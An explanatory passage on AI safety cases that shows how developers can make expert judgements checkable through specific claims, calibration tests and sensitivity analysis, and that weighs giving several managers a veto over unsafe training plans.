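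Even if judgement is unavoidable, a developer can make it easier to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured and defensible arguments. An expert can defend a judgement against criticism only if it is specific enough to be wrong, such as "novices can use at most three answers a day" rather than "the assumptions are conservative".

Experts can also write down their estimates before a test and compare them with the results. Suppose they give 20 ranges, each of which they are 90% sure contains the true value. If only 12 do, instead of the expected 18 or so, the experts are overconfident, and the developer should widen the ranges it uses for quantities it can't test. This assumes that experts are about as overconfident about those quantities as about the ones that can be tested. They may well be more overconfident, because they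 have had no feedback on them.

A developer can also report how wrong each judgement would have to be to change the decision. If the estimated risk is 30% of the acceptable level and is proportional to the number of misusers, the experts could have underestimated that number by a factor of up to 3.3 without the true risk exceeding that level. If they also underestimated each misuser's chance of success, the errors multiply, so underestimating both by a factor of two would put the true risk at 120% of the acceptable level.

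OpenAI's proposal to give several managers a veto is another check on judgement. If each of three managers would spot 60% of unsafe plans, and they judged independently, together they would stop 94% of unsafe plans (1 − 0.4³). If each also wrongly rejected 10% of safe plans, together they would reject 27% of them. But all three would read the same safety case. If it omits a threat that none of them knows about, the second and third vetoes add nothing. The managers would be more independent if each had to list the ways the plan could fail before reading the training team's argument.
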